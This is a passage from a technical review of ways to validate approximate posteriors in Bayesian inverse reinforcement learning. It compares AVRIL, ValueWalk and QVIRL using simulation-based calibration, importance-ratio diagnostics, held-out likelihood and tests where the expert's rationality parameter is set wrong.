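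On eight-by-eight grids with random starting states, like those in the 2026 test, Reward-EIG did about as well as rules aimed at regret. It might have been a poor choice for testing apprentices, because learning about rewards need not improve decisions, and on a ten-by-ten grid with only two starting states it did much worse than a rule aimed at regret.

A more serious limitation is that AVRIL's curve combines the effects of two faults. Poor uncertainty estimates may lead the learner to select the wrong demonstrations, but AVRIL's means would probably be wrong even with good demonstrations. Running ValueWalk on the demonstrations selected using AVRIL, and AVRIL on those selected using ValueWalk, would separate these faults. If ValueWalk did well with AVRIL's data, the queries were adequate and AVRIL's inference was at fault.

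*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, argues that active learning may be the wrong way to evaluate an approximate posterior. A learner that chooses its own data gets a biased sample, and this bias can help or harm the learner regardless of how accurate its posterior is. In the thesis's experiments, correcting for the bias could reverse the ranking of the models.

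For bandits, where the posterior also guides data collection, *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) proves that a suitable algorithm can bring the average loss per step down to zero if the KL divergences between the approximate and exact posteriors are bounded in both directions. A small divergence in only one direction does not guarantee this, even if it is small for every option separately. Nobody has proved a similar result for a learner that sees only an expert's choices.

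## What can be checked when no exact posterior is available?

Long MCMC runs can supply a reference posterior for a gridworld with a few dozen tiles, but not for a video game played from raw pixels. Without a reference posterior, a researcher can test an approximation on simulated experts, compare its density with the prior times the likelihood, or see how well it predicts actions that the learner has not seen. Each check misses some errors that a reference posterior would reveal.

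### Ranking the true reward

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that needs only a prior and a way to simulate data. For rewards, one trial would have four steps:

1. Draw a reward function from the prior.
2. Solve for its optimal Q-values and simulate demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert.
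3. Run the inference method on the demonstrations and draw, say, 100 reward functions from the result.
4. Count how many of the 100 give a chosen tile a lower reward than the true one. This count is the rank.

If the inference is exact, every rank from 0 to 100 is equally likely, because the true reward is then distributed like one more draw from the posterior. A posterior that is too narrow produces a U-shaped histogram, with too many ranks at the two ends. One that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and a biased one produces a slope. MCMC samples need thinning first, because strongly correlated samples also put too many ranks at the ends.

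Such errors would be easy to see in the two-exit example (an original calculation). The mean-field fit gives each exit's reward less than a fifth of its true variance. Over many trials, the true reward would fall below the fit's 5% quantile 24% of the time. The same fit is too wide for the difference between the two rewards, which would fall below its 5% quantile only 1.2% of the time. The histogram is therefore U-shaped for each exit's reward and humped for the difference, so a researcher should rank whatever quantity the apprentice will use, such as the return of a route.

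Ranks test credible intervals of every level at once, so they can detect errors that coverage at a single level misses. *Generative Modeling* (2025) describes an epidemic model where coverage looked nearly right but the ranks showed a mismatch in three of the parameters.

A method that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior passes the usual version of the test, just as it passes a coverage check. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by also ranking the likelihood of the data. In the two-exit example, the demonstrations would be more likely under the true reward than under a draw from the prior about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from the exact posterior. AVRIL with a small $\lambda$ returns roughly the prior, so it could pass the test on rewards but should fail the one on likelihood.

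An approximation can pass simulation-based calibration (SBC) on average over the prior and still give a poor posterior for the observed demonstrations. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests inference conditional on the observed data, drawing parameters from the posterior instead of the prior. A reward learner without an exact posterior would have to draw them from the approximation it is testing. If that approximation missed one explanation of the expert's behaviour, the test would never simulate an expert who fits that explanation.

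Nobody appears to have used simulation-based calibration on a reward posterior from inverse reinforcement learning. The closest example is *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which applies the method to a model of one-off choices with unknown utilities and a softmax choice rule, using 999 simulated datasets. The paper warns that uniform ranks for each parameter do not show that the joint posterior is correct.

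The 2026 coverage test by Bajgar and colleagues came close to a rank test, since they drew the rewards of 100 grids from the learner's prior. To complete it, they would have had to record ranks rather than only 90% coverage, which would have required no further inference, and choose all the terminal tiles at random to match the learner's model.

### Importance ratios

A researcher can also examine an approximation for one particular set of demonstrations. The exact posterior density is known up to a constant, so each reward function $R_i$ drawn from $q$ has an importance ratio

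$$w_i = \frac{p(D \mid R_i)\, p(R_i)}{q(R_i)}$$

If $q$ were exact, all the ratios would be equal. An overconfident $q$ gives most draws a low ratio and a few draws an enormous one, as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates. The enormous ratios come from the tails, where $q$ has far too little probability.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, turn this into a diagnostic by fitting a heavy-tailed curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest ratios (the top 95 for 1,000 draws). The fitted shape parameter, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the tail is. They consider the approximation close enough if $\hat k$ is below 0.5, usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. Below 0.7, weighting the draws by their smoothed ratios also reduces the approximation's errors.

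If both distributions are Gaussian, the value that $\hat k$ estimates has a simple form (again an original calculation). In the direction where $q$ is narrowest relative to $p$, it is

$$k = 1 - \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}$$

The threshold of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a standard deviation that is 55% of the correct one. In the two-exit example, the mean-field fit gives the sum of the rewards a tenth of its true variance, so $k$ is 0.9 and the diagnostic should reject the fit. It would reject the fit even for a risk-neutral apprentice, although the means are exactly right.

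For such an apprentice, Yao and colleagues offer a more lenient version of simulation-based calibration. It checks only whether the rank histogram is symmetric, so a symmetric U shape passes. Symmetry indicates whether the centre of the approximation is biased on average. However, the test concerns the median, which in a skewed reward posterior differs from the mean that the apprentice needs.

An approximation that is too wide produces no extreme ratios, so $\hat k$ is of little use for detecting excess width. It also does not detect a missing mode. Suppose $q$ covers only the explanation with 70% of the posterior probability and fits that part well. Every draw then has nearly the same ratio, so $\hat k$ does not reveal the missing 30%. Yao and colleagues suggest restarting the fit from widely scattered points to look for other modes.

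The $\hat k$ diagnostic also works less well with many unknowns. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) notes this problem and reports that $\hat k$ was not effective for judging its estimates of supernova distances. A high $\hat k$ for a 64-tile reward function may therefore reflect many small errors that hardly affect the apprentice.

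Neither the ValueWalk paper nor the QVIRL paper reports $\hat k$, although computing it in their gridworlds would take little time. The formula that Bajgar and colleagues derived for ValueWalk gives the density of a table of Q-values without planning, and the same approach works for state values. A researcher could draw tables of state values from QVIRL's fitted Gaussian, derive the rewards by subtraction and calculate the ratios. A smooth change of variables leaves $\hat k$ unchanged, so the result would also apply to the derived rewards, but it would not test QVIRL's further step of replacing the distribution of those rewards with a Gaussian.

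### The cost of each check

The table gives the number of inference runs and planning problems for typical settings. Simulation-based calibration uses 1,000 trials with 100 posterior draws each, and the other checks use 1,000 draws.

| Check | Inference runs | Planning problems |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, ranking rewards | 1,000 | 1,000, to simulate the experts |
| Calibration, ranking likelihoods | 1,000 | 101,000, or 1,000 if the method supplies Q-values |
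| $\hat k$ | 1 | 1,000, or none if $q$ is a distribution over values and the rules are known |
| Held-out actions | 1 | 1,000, or none if the method supplies Q-values |

The planning counts exclude any planning inside the inference method. In a gridworld, solving 101,000 planning problems at one millisecond each takes under two minutes, so inference takes most of the time. Outside Atari, each QVIRL run took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core, so 1,000 runs would take between 1.4 and 10.4 days. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

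Large errors take fewer trials to find. In 100 trials, about 5 true rewards would fall below the 5% quantile of an exact posterior, while about 24 would fall below the 5% quantile of the mean-field fit to the two exits.

The test is barely practical for Atari. One QVIRL run on Space Invaders took about seven hours on a graphics card, so even 100 trials would take a month on one card. Each trial would also require training a new expert on a reward function drawn from the prior.

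For Lunar Lander and the driving simulator Highway, Bajgar and colleagues adjusted the prior's length scales and overall width during training. Their prior therefore depends on the demonstrations, and a researcher would have to fix it before drawing from it for the test.

Training one network for all simulated datasets can reduce this computation. *Amortized Transport-Map Likelihoods for Hierarchical Inverse Problems with Application to Wetting* (2026) uses such a network to avoid a separate direct-sampling run for each trial. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) trains a network to replace the solver that finds a decision-maker's best action. Training took 10 minutes, and inferring the cost function behind 60 decisions then took 10 seconds, so 1,000 trials would take under three hours. The study could compare its posteriors with analytical solutions in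 simple cases. Its decisions do not involve planning many steps ahead, which is the computationally demanding part of reward inference.

### Predicting held-out actions

On larger tasks, researchers check held-out likelihood, the average log-probability that the learner gives to expert actions it was not trained on. It needs no simulated experts and works with real demonstrations.

If the prior and the expert model are right, the exact posterior has the highest expected predictive score. If either is wrong, an approximation can score higher. Yao and colleagues found this in a logistic regression, where a mean-field fit that was too narrow predicted new data better than the exact posterior. As they made the inputs more correlated, the fit moved further from the exact posterior, but its predictive score rose because the prediction task had become easier.

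The score also covers only states that the expert visits, so even behavioural cloning can do well on it.

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues used held-out likelihood on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). The learners received between 1 and 15 demonstrations and had no access to the environment. Both ValueWalk and AVRIL came close to the expert's return when given 15 demonstrations, but ValueWalk needed fewer to do so.

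ValueWalk's predictions also improved with more demonstrations, as a Bayesian learner's should. Their held-out log-likelihood rose, and their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell. AVRIL's log-likelihood rose consistently only in Lunar Lander, where it started at about −10 per action, far below the −1.39 that guessing uniformly among the four actions would score. AVRIL's entropy tended to rise with more data, which suggests that it was overconfident with little data.

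These results do not provide a reference posterior for the control tasks. ValueWalk ran for hours and AVRIL for minutes, but Bajgar and colleagues report no convergence statistic for these runs. For continuous states, ValueWalk also omits the determinant and estimates each next state from a single observed transition. Its advantage over AVRIL is therefore evidence that representing uncertainty about Q-values helps, but it does not measure how far AVRIL's posterior is from the exact one.

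The 2026 results were similar. In Lunar Lander and Highway, QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations to reach the expert's level than AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a non-Bayesian method that learns one Q-function. All the methods reached that level with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. QVIRL also predicted held-out actions well after a single demonstration, while the other methods overfitted. In Lunar Lander, choosing starting states by QVIRL's uncertainty worked much better than choosing them at random.

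### Good play and poor predictions

On Atari, Bajgar and colleagues trained each method on 20 demonstrations and kept five more for the likelihood test.

| Method | Pong, return | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, return | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
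| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

In Space Invaders, the returns of AVRIL and QVIRL differ by less than one standard error, but their log-likelihoods differ by more than 13. A method can earn a fair return with very poor predictive probabilities because the apprentice only needs to rank a good action highest, whereas the likelihood depends on the probability of every action the expert takes. In Pong, AVRIL played far worse than IQ-Learn but had a somewhat better log-likelihood, though that difference is within the noise.

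The likelihoods are not directly comparable because Bajgar and colleagues averaged QVIRL's action probabilities over its uncertainty about the Q-values, but calculated the other methods' probabilities from single estimates. Suppose the expert has two actions and takes the one whose Q-value the learner estimates to be 10 units lower, with $\beta$ at 1. A single estimate gives that action a log-probability of −10. If the learner has the same mean but a standard deviation of 10 for the difference, QVIRL's formula gives −1.9. A Bayesian learner should average, but less confident predictions would raise the likelihood for any overconfident method. A fairer test would first rescale each method's Q-values by a single constant, fitted on separate demonstrations.

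Even QVIRL's scores may be poor in absolute terms. Bajgar and colleagues do not give the scores' unit, but if they are averages per action, as in the control tasks, uniform guessing among the six actions in each game would score −1.79, better than every method in the table. QVIRL's lead would then show that it was less overconfident than the other methods, but its posterior could still be inaccurate.

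### When the expert model is wrong

All these tasks used simulated experts, and QVIRL received the same $\beta$ that had generated the demonstrations. With a human expert, nobody knows the right value of $\beta$ or whether the Boltzmann model is right. Simulation-based calibration cannot detect a wrong $\beta$ or a wrong model, because its simulated experts follow the learner's own model. A good $\hat k$ shows only that the approximation is close to the posterior under that model.

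Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong $\beta$ on QVIRL in gridworlds. They used four values of $\beta$, which produced experts ranging from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL with each value on each expert's demonstrations. They repeated this over 30 random seeds with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the learner and the expert assigned to the truly best action.

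With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed the expert was less rational than it really was. With more demonstrations, its performance depended more on how closely the assumed rationality matched the true value. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality seemed safer than overestimating it.

It is odd that a wrong assumption helped. A low $\beta$ may have offset some error in QVIRL's approximation. The result may also come from the score, which compares only the probability of the best action and so does not necessarily favour the most accurate posterior. Running ValueWalk with the same wrong values would help decide between these explanations, but Bajgar and colleagues scored QVIRL only against the demonstrator.

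A wrong $\beta$ can do more harm than a crude approximation. Boltzmann choices between the two exits depend only on $\beta$ times the difference in reward. If the learner assumes a $\beta$ four times too high, an estimated difference of 2 shrinks to 0.5, and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.25 (original calculation).

| Posterior for $r_1 - r_2$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Correct posterior probability in its 90% interval |
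|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, right $\beta$ | 1.89 | 0.97 | 90% |
| Mean-field, right $\beta$ | 1.89 | 1.34 | 98% |
| Exact, $\beta$ four times too high | 0.50 | 0.25 | 12% |

Now suppose that reaching exit 1 reduces the return by one unit more than reaching exit 2 does. A risk-neutral apprentice with the mean-field fit still correctly goes to exit 1, but one with the exact posterior for the wrong $\beta$ goes to exit 2 and loses 0.89 in expected return. More computation would not reduce this loss, because the second apprentice's inference is already exact.

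None of the published gridworld tests measures approximation error and model error on the same problems. The comparisons with MCMC give the learner the correct $\beta$, and the test with wrong values of $\beta$ has no MCMC reference. An experiment could measure both errors by running ValueWalk and QVIRL on the same demonstrations, each with a right and a wrong value of $\beta$, and comparing the regret of the four resulting apprentices.

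### From gridworlds to larger tasks

AVRIL's main fault is that it relies on a single Q-function. This is part of the method's design, so the fault should carry over from gridworlds to larger problems. AVRIL's extreme overconfidence with few demonstrations in Lunar Lander fits this explanation. The gridworld tests predict its returns less well. AVRIL's mean policy did worse than random movement on the 100 grids, yet AVRIL played Space Invaders about as well as QVIRL. The gridworld failure came from planning with the learned reward, which the apprentice did not need to do on Atari.

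QVIRL's accuracy is less certain to carry over, because the version for larger tasks has a different objective. In a gridworld, Bayes' rule fixes the balance between the likelihood and the KL term. For continuous states, Bajgar and colleagues train on small batches and minimise

$$\frac{\lambda}{|B_{\text{all}}|}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R_{B_{\text{all}}}) \,\Vert\, p(R_{B_{\text{all}}})\big) \;-\; \sum_{(s,a) \in B_{\text{expert}}} \log p(a \mid s)$$

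where $B_{\text{expert}}$ is a batch of expert steps and $B_{\text{all}}$ adds other transitions, for example from the apprentice's own attempts. For a fixed $\lambda$ and batch size, this objective gives the KL term the same weight whether the learner has one demonstration or fifteen. Under Bayes' rule, its weight relative to the average log-likelihood per action would fall by a factor of fifteen. Unless the user lowers $\lambda$ as data accumulate, the posterior may therefore stay too wide with many demonstrations or be too narrow with few. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge that the natural weighting is lost, but do not report how $\lambda$ affects the posterior's width.

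They could test this by running the continuous version, with its neural network, small batches and sampled transitions, on the same 100 gridworlds and comparing the results with the ValueWalk samples they already have. Repeating the comparison with 5, 50 and 500 demonstrations would show whether the continuous version's posterior narrows at the right rate.
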